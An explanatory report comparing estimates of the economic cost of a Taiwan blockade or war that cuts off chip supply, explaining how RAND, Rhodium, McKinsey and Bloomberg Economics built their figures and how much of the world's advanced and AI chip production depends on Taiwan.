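# The economic cost of a Taiwan blockade or war that disrupts chip supply

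## What the estimates measure and how the main figures compare

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, or a war over the island, would cut off the rest of the world from the factories that make most of its advanced chips. Since 2016, research institutes, consultants and economists have estimated the damage at anywhere from about $490 billion to more than $10 trillion. The estimates are based on different scenarios and measure different things, which explains much of the range.

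### Chips, foundries and Taiwan

A chip is a set of miniature circuits on a piece of silicon. Logic chips carry out computations, memory chips store data, and many simpler parts handle power, radio signals and sensors. Logic chips bring in 42% of the industry's revenue, according to a report by Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of US chip companies. Engineers grade manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Leading-edge logic chips, often those at 10 nanometres or below, run smartphones, servers and AI systems. Mature chips are made with older processes and do simpler jobs in cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

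Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but pay foundries to make them. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), earns 70% of foundry revenue worldwide, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Smaller Taiwanese foundries such as UMC and PSMC concentrate on mature chips. Chips make up a small part of the price of a car, but the car cannot run without them. Industries that build chips directly into their products account for almost $6 trillion of output a year, or 5.3% of the world total.

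The Taiwan Strait also carried more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade in 2022. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares such a crisis with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war, which cut off oil, gas and fertiliser and led the International Monetary Fund to warn of a possible world recession.

### Quarantine, blockade and war

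Taiwan has 23 million people and its own elected government. China's government regards the island as part of its territory and has repeatedly declined to rule out using force. The United States avoids saying whether it would defend Taiwan.

A quarantine is the mildest action that analysts discuss. Chinese coast guard or customs officers would inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turn some back. In a blockade, China's armed forces would try to stop most or all ships and aircraft. A quarantine can become a blockade. Bloomberg Economics thinks China might begin a blockade under the guise of customs rules, with the coast guard close to the island and the navy behind it. But the economic difference is large, because under a quarantine many chips could still leave Taiwan, and fuel and materials could still arrive.

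In a war scenario, a Chinese attack draws in the United States. Besides the loss of Taiwan's exports, the costs come from damaged factories, dangerous sea lanes across East Asia and a collapse of trade between the world's two largest economies. Analysts usually assume that the fighting stays in the region and that neither side uses nuclear weapons, so even their worst-case estimates exclude the costs of a wider or nuclear war.

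### Revenue, activity at risk and GDP

Headline writers use the word "cost" for three different quantities. Lost industry revenue is sales that a particular group of companies fails to make. Activity at risk is the yearly sales, trade or finance that a disruption could reach, whether or not it would disappear. GDP loss is how far a year's total output falls below what it would have been without the conflict.

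An invented example shows how far these can differ. A foundry sells a chip for $50 to a phone maker, which puts it into a phone and sells the phone to a shop for $400. The shop sells the phone to a customer for $500. Suppose the foundry buys no inputs and the phone maker buys only the chip. The three companies' revenues add up to $950, but the customer has received one phone worth $500.

Economists avoid the overlap by counting value added, which is a producer's output minus the inputs it bought. The foundry adds $50, the phone maker $350 and the shop $100. These add up to $500, the phone's contribution to GDP. The $950 figure counts the chip three times and the phone maker's work twice.

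Now suppose a blockade keeps the chip from reaching the phone maker. If nobody adjusts, the three companies lose $950 in revenue and GDP falls by $500. GDP falls by less if the phone maker finds another chip, or if the customer buys something else from a producer with spare capacity. It falls by more if the customer is a courier who cannot work without a phone. An estimate of activity at risk could include all $950 plus the $400 bank loan the shop used to buy its stock, even though a loan is not output.

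The best-known figure for activity at risk comes from *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a 2022 note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. Rhodium estimated that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk, and said it was not claiming to estimate GDP losses. Some press reports nonetheless presented Rhodium's work as an estimate of costs or losses. Fox Business titled its article *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*, and investingLive (2022) described research that Rhodium had done for the US State Department as an estimate of "$2.5tn in economic losses".

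### Three earlier estimates

The oldest widely cited figures are for a war and have little to do with chips. Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola (2016), of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated for the US Army that a severe year-long war between the United States and China would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35% and US GDP by 5 to 10%. The war could start over any of several regional disputes, including Taiwan. Fighting would make the sea and air from the Yellow Sea to the South China Sea too dangerous for commercial traffic, even without a formal American blockade. Most of China's trade crosses that zone, unlike most American trade. Gompert and colleagues thought losing seaborne energy supplies would hurt China especially badly.

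Nearly all of the Chinese loss, and most of the American one, runs through trade. An appendix to RAND's *War with China* (2016) gives the arithmetic. Earlier research had found that trade between enemies drops by 80% on average when a war starts, and that it fell by 96 and 97% in the two world wars. The authors settled on 90% for trade between the United States and China, which stood at $562 billion in 2013. They then borrowed a rule from the economists Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer, under which each percentage point on the ratio of trade to GDP goes with 1.97% more GDP per person. Run backwards, the rule becomes:

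GDP loss in % ≈ 1.97 × (lost trade ÷ GDP, in %)

Losing 90% of US-China trade would remove about $506 billion in trade. That is roughly 3% of US GDP, and the estimated loss to US GDP is twice that, or 6%. The same trade is about 5% of China's smaller GDP, so China's estimated loss is 10%. China would also lose 80% of its trade with the rest of East Asia and half of its trade with the world, which raises its estimated loss to 30% of GDP.

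The other two channels add little. The consumption estimate uses a fall of about 4%, taken from a study of past wars. That costs the United States 3% of GDP and China 2%, because Chinese households account for a smaller share of spending. Lost income from investments abroad is negligible, at $9 billion for the United States and $500 million for China. Adding the channels together gives about 9% for the United States and 32% for China, both within the published ranges.

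This estimate relies on a chain of rules of thumb, not an econometric model of either economy, and was presented as illustrative. The least reliable step is probably the Frankel and Romer rule, which comes from comparing incomes across countries that trade more or less with the world. It describes a long-run relationship, and a sudden stop in trade could do more or less harm than the rule implies.

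The authors also left out destroyed infrastructure, seized assets and the effect of a world recession on the two combatants. They noted that East Asian factories depend on one another's parts but did not quantify this, and they did not account for a chip shortage. Their estimate of lost US trade includes only trade with China. A war that also interrupted US trade with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would probably cost the United States more than they calculated.

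Five years later, Varas and colleagues estimated the losses from a chip disruption without a war. In their scenario, Taiwan's foundries stop completely for one year and lose $42 billion in revenue. Makers of electronic devices lose $490 billion, about 12 times as much, because a missing chip holds up the sale of a whole device. The same report gives a more extreme example, in which losing $60 million to $100 million worth of one etching gas would cost memory-chip makers $10 billion to $18 billion in sales.

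The $490 billion figure is based on estimates of the share of computers, servers, smartphones, automotive electronics and industrial cameras that relies on chips from Taiwanese factories. Only a footnote explains the method, and it doesn't list the shares or mention any allowance for chip inventories or substitute chips.

The figure measures device makers' lost revenue, so it is not a low estimate of the GDP loss, though it often appears at the bottom of lists that otherwise contain GDP losses. Revenue includes the value of the parts device makers buy, so it exceeds their value added, which is what counts toward GDP. But the figure leaves out losses beyond the device makers, including those at car plants idled by a lack of electronics and at shops and online services further down the supply chain, as well as any fall in financial markets. It also describes the chip market of about 2020, before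 the AI boom.

Soon afterwards, the SIA commissioned a second study from the consulting firm McKinsey and kept it confidential. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, had urged chip executives in February 2022 to study their exposure to Taiwan. Mickle disclosed the main results in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation of February 2026. McKinsey concluded that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce US output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. Many of the largest US technology companies had enough chips to keep going for several months.

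The percentages and dollar figures are consistent with each other. Dividing the dollar losses by the percentages implies economies of about $23 trillion and $17.5 trillion, close to their actual sizes in 2021. Little else can be checked, because Mickle describes a cut in the supply of chips from Taiwan but does not say how long McKinsey assumed it would last, how McKinsey estimated the output lost from the chip shortage, or whether it also included a financial crash or a breakdown in trade.

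Those gaps matter because the US figure is so high. Bloomberg Economics puts the US loss at 3.2% in a year-long blockade and 6.6% in a war. McKinsey may have assumed that a missing chip stops far more production, or included other kinds of shocks. Nobody can tell which without the report, and few people have it.

Two of McKinsey's figures are also easy to misread. Its $2.5 trillion is a fall in American output, whereas the $2.5 trillion in press reports about Rhodium is a worldwide figure from a different study. McKinsey also wrote that Taiwan "enabled" about $10 trillion of world GDP, which describes how much output depends on the island and is not a forecast that all of it would be lost.

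### The figures side by side

Bloomberg Economics issued estimates in January 2024 and again in February 2026. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprints the 2024 estimates, and *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), repeats the 2024 figures for a war.

| Year | Author | Scenario | Duration | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | RAND | Severe US–China war | One year | GDP loss | China 25–35%, US 5–10% |
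| 2021 | Varas and colleagues (BCG and SIA) | Taiwan's foundries stop | One year | Lost industry revenue | $490 billion for device makers |
| 2022 | McKinsey for the SIA, in Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Not disclosed | GDP loss | US 11% ($2.5 trillion), China 16% ($2.8 trillion) |
| 2022 | Rhodium Group | Blockade | Annualised, at the start of the blockade | Activity at risk | Over $2 trillion |
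| 2024 | Bloomberg Economics, in USIP | War | First year | GDP loss | World 10% (about $10 trillion) |
| 2024 | Bloomberg Economics, in The Day | Blockade | First year | GDP loss | World 5% |
| 2026 | Bloomberg Economics | War | First year | GDP loss | World 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| 2026 | Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | One year | GDP loss | World 5.3% |

To interpret a figure, readers need to know which scenario it assumes. In Bloomberg's 2026 report alone, the estimated first-year loss ranges from 0.2% of world GDP for only heightened tensions to 9.6% for a war. The table does not include a cost estimate for a quarantine on its own.

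Bloomberg Economics assumed a year of disruption for simplicity, though it considers a few months plausible for a war and expects a blockade to end much sooner than its model assumes. Dividing an annual figure by 12 does not give the cost of a month, because companies would first run down their stocks, and idle factories could need months to restart after shipping resumed. According to *Scared Strait*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), investors would react well before factories did, but financial distress would do substantial harm to the rest of the economy only if the crisis dragged on. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* treats any estimate of the cost as speculative because the scope, intensity and duration of a conflict are all unknown.

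The estimates also differ in what they measure and whose losses they count. RAND covered only the two combatants, and Varas and colleagues counted the sales of chip foundries and device makers. A world average also doesn't show how much losses vary between countries. In Bloomberg's war scenario, South Korea loses 23% of its GDP and the United States loses 6.6%.

The estimates include different responses to the crisis, which readers can easily miss. Rhodium left out sanctions and any military reaction. Bloomberg's blockade scenario includes 50% tariffs between the United States and China, so part of that loss comes from retaliation and would occur even if every chip arrived. Responses such as stockpiling beforehand or rerouting trade reduce the damage, so an estimate that omits them is probably too high for a short crisis. Leaving out sanctions probably makes an estimate too low for a crisis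 in which governments retaliate.

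## How Rhodium and Bloomberg calculated their figures

Rhodium added up the trade and sales that depend on Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics chose a set of shocks and used economic models to estimate how much they would reduce GDP. Both assumed that losing a given share of the world's chips would mean losing the same share of the goods that need them.

### Rhodium's sum

The amounts behind the total that Rhodium Group published add up to about $2.4 trillion:

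$565 billion (trade with Taiwan) + $1.6 trillion (sales of chip-using industries) + $270 billion (trade with China) ≈ $2.4 trillion

That is close to the $2.5 trillion that investingLive reported for Rhodium's State Department research, so the two figures probably come from similar calculations.

Taiwan's imports and exports came to $922 billion in 2021. That total counts some parts twice, because Taiwanese companies import them, build them into other products and export them again. To avoid this, Rhodium used an OECD database that traces where value is added. Rhodium found $373 billion of foreign value added sold to Taiwan and $192 billion of Taiwanese value added sold abroad, for a total of $565 billion. It left electronics and motor vehicles out of this amount because it counted them separately.

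The $1.6 trillion is revenue that makers of cars, smartphones, computers and similar products could lose in a year. Rhodium assumed that each industry's loss would match TSMC's share of its chips:

Revenue at risk = industry's yearly revenue × TSMC's share of the industry's chips

Rhodium cites estimates that TSMC makes 70% of smartphone chipsets and 35% of automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that control a car's functions. For example, an industry with $100 billion in sales that gets 35% of its chips from TSMC would have $35 billion of those sales at risk. Rhodium did not publish the revenue and chip share it used for each industry, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

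The $270 billion estimate is based on a fall in bank lending for trade. Banks lend importers and exporters $6.5 trillion to $8 trillion a year while goods are in transit, and these loans support up to a third of world trade. In a crisis over Taiwan, banks would lend less to Chinese companies, partly because they would expect sanctions. Rhodium assumed that loans for trade with China would become at least as scarce as trade loans were in the 2008 financial crisis, when the shortage caused almost a fifth of the drop in world trade.

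Rhodium says its total is a minimum because it leaves out sanctions, fighting and second-order effects. Rhodium thinks the second-order effects would probably add trillions of dollars, including losses at delivery, ride-hailing and entertainment companies that depend on equipment containing Taiwanese chips. The total also excludes the more than $1 trillion of mainland Chinese shares and bonds that foreigners held in 2022, which they might sell in a panic.

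But lost GDP could be lower than the minimum estimate of activity at risk. The $1.6 trillion includes a component's value twice if it covers both the component's maker and the company that builds it into a product. A carmaker's revenue also includes the value of steel and tyres, which their makers might sell to someone else. Some of the Chinese trade that would lose its financing is in electronics that the chip shortage would already have stopped.

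The proportional rule could also make the revenue figure too low. A car needs many microcontrollers, and one missing part can stop the assembly line. Suppose a car uses ten types and each has a 35% chance of coming from TSMC. Only 0.65¹⁰ of cars, or about 1%, would then contain no TSMC part, so losing TSMC would at first stop nearly all production instead of 35%. Carmakers don't pick suppliers at random, so the true share of production stopped would be lower than in this example, but it could easily exceed 35%. Rhodium's rule also leaves out Taiwan's smaller foundries, which a blockade would cut off too.

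### Bloomberg's model, step by step

Bloomberg Economics started its February 2026 estimate with the chipmaking capacity the world would lose without Taiwan, which is 62% for leading-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. Bloomberg treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops, and assumes that output falls in line with chip supply. It therefore estimates that a blockade would cut output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60%, and output in industries that use older chips, including cars and home electronics, by 30%.

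In Bloomberg's war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, which removes 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chips. Chip factories elsewhere lose materials and packaging from Taiwan. Production outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other chip users. Chinese manufacturers can still buy the chips that China no longer exports, so their shortfall is only 30%.

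Bloomberg applies these cuts to five industries: electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other transport equipment. It then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate the effect on suppliers. Suppose carmakers spend $20 on metal for every $100 of cars they build. If car output falls by $30 billion, metal producers lose $6 billion in orders, so they buy less ore and electricity.

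Bloomberg then adds trade shocks. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, and US allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other. In the blockade scenario, tariffs are 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and US allies. Bloomberg uses tariffs as a stand-in for every kind of economic retaliation, including export bans and financial sanctions.

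The war scenario also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. Bloomberg used a transport model covering 1,380 ports to identify which trade flows pass through the affected ports, then estimated how much production depends on the lost exports. To avoid counting the same lost output twice, Bloomberg applies only the larger of the two shocks, missing chips or lost exports, to each industry. If missing chips would cut a country's car output by 65% and lost exports would cut it by 20%, the model uses 65%.

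Bloomberg's last step is to add a financial shock. It raises the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, by five standard deviations in a war and two in a blockade. The wartime jump is similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg uses a statistical model of how markets and economies move together to convert the shock into lost GDP.

Taiwan's own loss in a war does not come from these steps. Bloomberg simply assumed 40%, based on other modern conflicts.

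| First-year GDP loss | War, 2024 version | War, 2026 version | Blockade, 2024 version | Blockade, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 40% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| China | 16.7% | 11% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The 2026 war estimate also gives losses of 14.7% for Japan, 10.9% for the European Union, 8% for India and 6.1% for the United Kingdom. South Korea's loss of 23% is the largest outside Taiwan because the country is close to the fighting and deeply involved in electronics.

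Bloomberg published new figures for Europe in June 2026. Leonard's *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (2026) covers Europe's exposure, and CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026) reports that a war would cost the EU about $2 trillion in its first year. It puts the world loss at over 8%, apparently slightly below February's 9.6%. Germany would suffer most in the EU because its manufacturers rely on Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths. According to thepublic.info's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU*, output would fall by about 14% in Germany, compared with 8.8% in Italy, 7% in Spain and 6.5% in France.

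### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The world totals changed little between the two versions. The estimated loss from a war fell slightly as a share of GDP but rose from about $10 trillion to $10.6 trillion because the world economy had grown.

The inputs changed more. The 2024 version used 2018 trade data, according to the methodology in The Day, and the 2026 version uses 2022 data. The financial model stayed the same, but Bloomberg changed how it estimated the trade losses. In 2024 it used a World Trade Organization model of the world economy, while in 2026 it used the port data and estimated directly how much production depended on the lost exports.

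Bloomberg also revised its assumptions about how much output would fall. In 2024, it assumed that a blockade would cut output by 60% for advanced electronics and 35% for users of older chips. For a war, it assumed cuts of 85% and 62%, because it expected fighting to also severely limit chip production in South Korea and stop supplies of older chips from China and Japan. By 2026, Bloomberg assumed that China would keep its chips for its own factories, which probably explains much of the fall in China's estimated war loss from 16.7% to 11%.

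The similar totals are not independent confirmation of each other, because the same organisation chose the shocks and applied the same proportional rule both times. Bloomberg acknowledged in 2024 that its results depend significantly on its scenario assumptions and that the range of uncertainty is wide.

### How much of the loss comes directly from chips

The industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's value added. If every one of them cut its output by 60%, the direct loss would be:

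0.60 × 5.3% ≈ 3.2% of world GDP

In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, the direct loss from lower output in industries that use chips is at most 3.2% of world GDP. The actual figure is lower because Bloomberg cuts output by only 30% in car plants and other users of older chips. Bloomberg estimates the total blockade loss at 5.3% of world GDP, which by coincidence is also these industries' share of world GDP. At least 2.1 percentage points of that loss, or about two-fifths, must therefore come from suppliers, tariffs and financial markets. The same calculation for a war, assuming a 75% cut in all these industries, gives a direct loss of at most 4.0% of world GDP, out of a total of 9.6%.

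Bloomberg nevertheless attributes the blockade loss largely to missing chips and less to trade tensions. This is possible if the shortage badly damages suppliers. The result then depends on how the input-output tables translate losses in one industry into losses in others, as well as on how many phones and cars go unbuilt.

Disrupted shipping adds to the loss in a war, and it adds more if ships can't take another route. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) models the closure of the Malacca Strait, the waters between Taiwan and Luzon in the Philippines, and the passage near Korea. Taiwan loses 2.2% of its GDP if ships can still sail east of Taiwan or through Indonesia's Lombok and Sunda straits. If those detours are also closed, Taiwan loses 16.9%, Vietnam 19.2% and the world about 3.5%. Bloomberg's war scenario is closer to the severe case, because a detour doesn't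 help a ship if its destination port isn't operating.

### Does output fall in line with chip supply?

Economic theory supports the proportional rule for a short crisis. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, compare the effects of a disruption before and after companies adjust to it. At first, companies cannot change suppliers, and prices cannot rise to direct scarce parts to the most valuable uses. A factory with 5% fewer chips makes 5% fewer products. In the long run companies find other sources, and the cost is only the extra expense of making the chips:

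Short-run loss ≈ share of chips missing × value of all final goods that need them

Long-run loss ≈ fall in chipmakers' productivity × yearly spending on chips

Elliott and Jackson value the final goods that depend on chips at about $5 trillion and put spending on chips at $500 billion. A 5% disruption therefore costs about $250 billion in the short run and $25 billion in the long run. In the medium run, when prices have adjusted but workers cannot yet change jobs, the loss can be anywhere between those two amounts. The long-run formula works only for small disruptions, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of losing most of the world's leading-edge chips.

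The short-run formula gives an upper limit on the loss. The loss reaches that limit if, for example, every producer of a part suffers the same shock and all the buyers use the same inputs. It can be smaller if some buyers have a second supplier. Elliott and Jackson also cite research on natural disasters that found companies could hardly replace missing inputs within a quarter but could partly replace them within a year. Bloomberg applies the short-run formula for a whole year, so it probably overstates the losses in the later months.

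A 60% shortage would cost $3 trillion under the short-run formula, or about 2.7% of the $110 trillion world economy implied by Bloomberg's war figures. That is about half the loss Bloomberg estimates for a blockade. The $3 trillion already includes the work of suppliers, since the price of a finished product covers its parts. But the comparison is rough, because Elliott and Jackson's $5 trillion is a round number used as an example and is less than the almost $6 trillion of value added that Bloomberg counts in the chip-using industries alone.

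Bloomberg's industry analysts expect very different losses for products that its model groups together. Smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% once shops and distributors run out of stock. PC makers would lose only 30% to 40% of their revenue, because Intel, which has more than 70% of the PC processor market, could fill part of the gap. Taiwan supplies about 18% of carmakers' chips, but the model cuts car production by 30% in a blockade.

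### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The best-known recent example of missing chips stopping factories is the car industry in 2021. In September of that year, the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast in *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles because of the shortage and lose $210 billion in revenue, or about $27,000 per lost vehicle. The forecast was nearly double the firm's May estimate. Many of the missing parts were cheap. Bain (2021), another consulting firm, identified older chips as the main bottleneck and put their typical price at a dollar or two.

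The US Department of Commerce found in a survey that chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. The Japan Times (2021) reported that by September carmakers were using up their stockpiles and other industries had no chips to spare.

Rhodium Group used the episode to show what a blockade might do, but its figures for lost car production are much larger than the full-year falls in ACEA's *Economic and Market Report* (2022), from the European carmakers' association:

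| Fall in passenger car production | Rhodium | ACEA, 2021 against 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 13% | 5.7% |
| Germany | Nearly 20% | 13.2% |
| Italy | Over 25% | 7.9% |

Rhodium cites *The semiconductor shortage and its implication for euro area trade* (Attinasi, De Stefani and colleagues, 2021), an article by economists at the European Central Bank. Its production data end in March 2021 and compare the first quarter of 2021 with the last quarter of 2020, so Rhodium's percentages seem to describe a sharp fall over a few months, not the whole year. The annual figures are also imperfect, because the pandemic had already reduced output in 2020. EU plants built over 4 million fewer cars in 2021 than in 2019.

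World car production rose by 2.7% in 2021, according to ACEA. AlixPartners' estimate is consistent with this rise because it measures how many more vehicles carmakers would have built with enough chips. AlixPartners also noted shortages of resin, steel and labour, so the chip shortage may not account for every unbuilt car.

The supply of chips grew in 2021 too. Manufacturers shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips, and sales of automotive chips rose 34.3% to $26.4 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021* (2022). Higher prices could explain part of the rise in sales, but physical production also increased. The area of silicon shipped rose 14%, according to *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022) from SEMI, a trade body for chip suppliers.

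The shortage arose because demand grew faster than supply and carmakers had low priority. Their chip purchases had collapsed in early 2020, while people working from home bought more computers. According to the OECD's *Supply side disruptions are dragging down the automotive sector* (2021), cars accounted for only about a tenth of chip demand and computers and communications for two-thirds, so chip buyers in computers and communications got priority.

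The 2021 chip shortage is good evidence that a lack of cheap chips can stop production of expensive goods. But chip supply rose that year, so nobody can use the shortage to measure how output responds to a 30% or 60% fall in supply, which makes it poor evidence for Bloomberg's percentages. Phone and computer makers had priority for chips in 2021, but a blockade would hit them hardest because they depend most on Taiwan's leading-edge factories.

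### Reasons the loss could be smaller or larger

Bloomberg Economics expects chip stockpiles to run out within weeks, so they could keep some factories running through a short blockade but would do little to reduce the loss from one that lasted a year.

Manufacturers could also redesign products around chips from elsewhere, though Chatham House notes that they would have to change their software and recertify the product, which can take a long time. This is more practical for cars than for phones, because battery-electric cars rely heavily on chips of 28 nanometres or larger, which are easier to replace than the newest processors.

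Giving scarce chips to the most valuable products first could reduce the loss further. Suppose 50 chips go into machines worth $1,000 each and 50 into gadgets worth $100 each, so total output is $55,000. If 30 chips disappear and every buyer loses the same share, output falls by 30%, or $16,500. If the gadget makers give up all 30, output falls by only $3,000, or 5.5%. This works only when both products can use the same chip. A car's microcontroller, for example, cannot replace a phone's processor.

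The loss would be larger if many products contained a Taiwanese part that nobody else could make. Bloomberg tested an extreme case in which all production in chip-using industries stops during a war. The global loss rose to 14% of GDP in the 2024 version and to more than 15% in the 2026 version. At most 5.3 percentage points of the 2026 figure could come directly from the idle industries, so the other channels would account for almost 10 points.

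Financial markets could also fall further than the model assumes. The largest US technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500 share index, and TSMC's ten biggest customers are together worth $14 trillion. Bloomberg warns that a crash in AI shares and a slump in investment could push the US loss above its estimate.

CSIS studied this risk by asking hedge funds, banks, pension funds and multinational companies how they would respond to imagined crises. It concluded that if war broke out or seemed imminent, the market reaction would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions, at least in the near term. Even a collision between a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet could make hedge funds sell large holdings within hours. People may behave differently when their money is at stake. The exercises also did not produce a GDP figure.

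Bloomberg's US war estimate also leaves out the loss of critical minerals and magnets, which come largely from China. Bloomberg expects China to ban these exports almost immediately in a war. Factories with enough chips might then have to stop for lack of magnets.

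## Taiwan's share of chips, the time to replace it and the effect on AI computing

Bloomberg Economics began its calculation with Taiwan's 62% share of the world's leading-edge logic capacity. Politicians and journalists usually put Taiwan's share of "advanced" chips at 90% or more. The figures come from different years and use different cut-offs and measures, and the higher ones are closer to Taiwan's share of AI chips.

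### Where 92%, 90%, 62% and 97% come from

The 92% figure comes from Varas and colleagues and is Taiwan's share of installed capacity in 2019 for logic chips below 10 nanometres. Installed capacity is the number of wafers that factories could process. South Korea had the other 8%. Others who repeated the figure described it differently. Rhodium Group wrote that Taiwan "produces" 92% of these chips, although factories do not always use all their capacity. The US trade commission, USITC, kept the word "capacity" but gave the figure alongside data for 2021. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), attributed the whole 92% to TSMC.

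The 90% figure is probably a rounded version of the same number. SEMI (2023) put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at "over 90%", and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gave the same figure for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI. Mickle wrote that Taiwan makes 90% of "high-end" chips but didn't define "high-end" in nanometres. The 97% figure comes from a speech by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, at Davos in January 2026. Mickle noted that it was slightly higher than industry estimates.

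Newer estimates of Taiwan's share of capacity are lower. BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) gives Taiwan 69% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea 31%. New South Korean factories probably explain part of the fall from 92%, and some of the rest may come from analysts counting different factories. Bloomberg Economics' figure of 62% uses 2024 data and draws on BCG and SIA's research.

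Including less advanced chips lowers Taiwan's share further. OECD's *The chip landscape* puts Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nanometres at 1.55 million wafers a month as of September 2025, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Taiwan has 56% of the combined capacity of these three, so its share of the world total must be lower.

Foundry shares leave out companies that make only their own chips. A researcher quoted by Taipei Times (2023) said Taiwan had 80% of foundry production at 7 nanometres and below, and expected that share to fall to 66% in 2026. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers chips of every kind and includes TSMC's plants abroad.

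| Share | Source | Date of data | Chips covered | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Varas and colleagues | 2019 | Logic below 10 nm | Taiwan's installed capacity |
| 69% | BCG and SIA | 2022 | Logic below 10 nm | Taiwan's installed capacity |
| 80% | Taipei Times | 2023 | 7 nm and below | Taiwan's share among foundries |
| 62% | Bloomberg Economics | 2024 | Cutting-edge logic | Taiwan's installed capacity |
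| Under 56% | Calculated from OECD | September 2025 | Logic below 20 nm | Taiwan's installed capacity |
| 72.5% | Focus Taiwan | Second quarter of 2026 | All foundry chips | TSMC's revenue |

The best of these figures for the share of the world's leading-edge capacity that a blockade would cut off is 62%. But it probably understates how much production would stop in the first year. Samsung and Intel have struggled to find customers for their newest plants, so Taiwan's share of output is likely to be higher than its share of capacity. Customers couldn't move to the spare capacity quickly, because getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

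### Wafers, packaging and memory for AI chips

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. The processor begins as a die, a small rectangle of circuits cut from a wafer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced wafers. Taiwan's share is slightly smaller because TSMC also makes some in Arizona.

The second step is advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor sits beside stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and memory. It found that a shortage of CoWoS capacity was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC essentially controls this step, so packaging may depend on Taiwan even more than wafer production does.

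Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use is made outside Taiwan, by South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. By the end of 2025 this memory accounted for 63% of what the four largest AI chip designers spent on components, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 15% for packaging and 13 to 14% for the processor dies. Losing Taiwan would stop processor production and packaging, which cost less than the memory, and the memory would have no processors to go with it. A war that also closed South Korean ports would cut off much of the memory.

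### Arizona, Intel and Samsung

TSMC's first chip factory, or fab, in Arizona began commercial production in late 2024. In early 2026 the company was installing equipment in a second fab, due to start mass production in 2027, and building a third, according to *TSMC's US Advanced Chip Output Under 15% by 2029, Expert Estimates*. TSMC has committed $165 billion to six fabs, two assembly plants and a research centre. Mickle reports that the company has also agreed to buy land for at least five more plants.

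Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to be in the United States by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029. An economist quoted by Focus Taiwan expected less than 15% of TSMC's high-end production to be there by then.

Arizona's output would also be of limited use for AI during a blockade. Nvidia's first American-made AI chip, which the company celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until the planned assembly plants or another company can do that work, a blockade would hold up AI chips from Arizona. Ordinary packaging lines cannot simply take over from CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, even though more than a third of the world's ordinary packaging capacity was outside Taiwan and mainland China in 2021.

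Intel and Samsung are the only other companies with comparable manufacturing technology. In July 2025, Samsung found the first customer, Tesla, for its new plant in Taylor, Texas. Nvidia has invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple's engineers have been evaluating Intel's manufacturing. According to Mickle, American-made chips cost over 25% more, which helps explain why customers waited so long.

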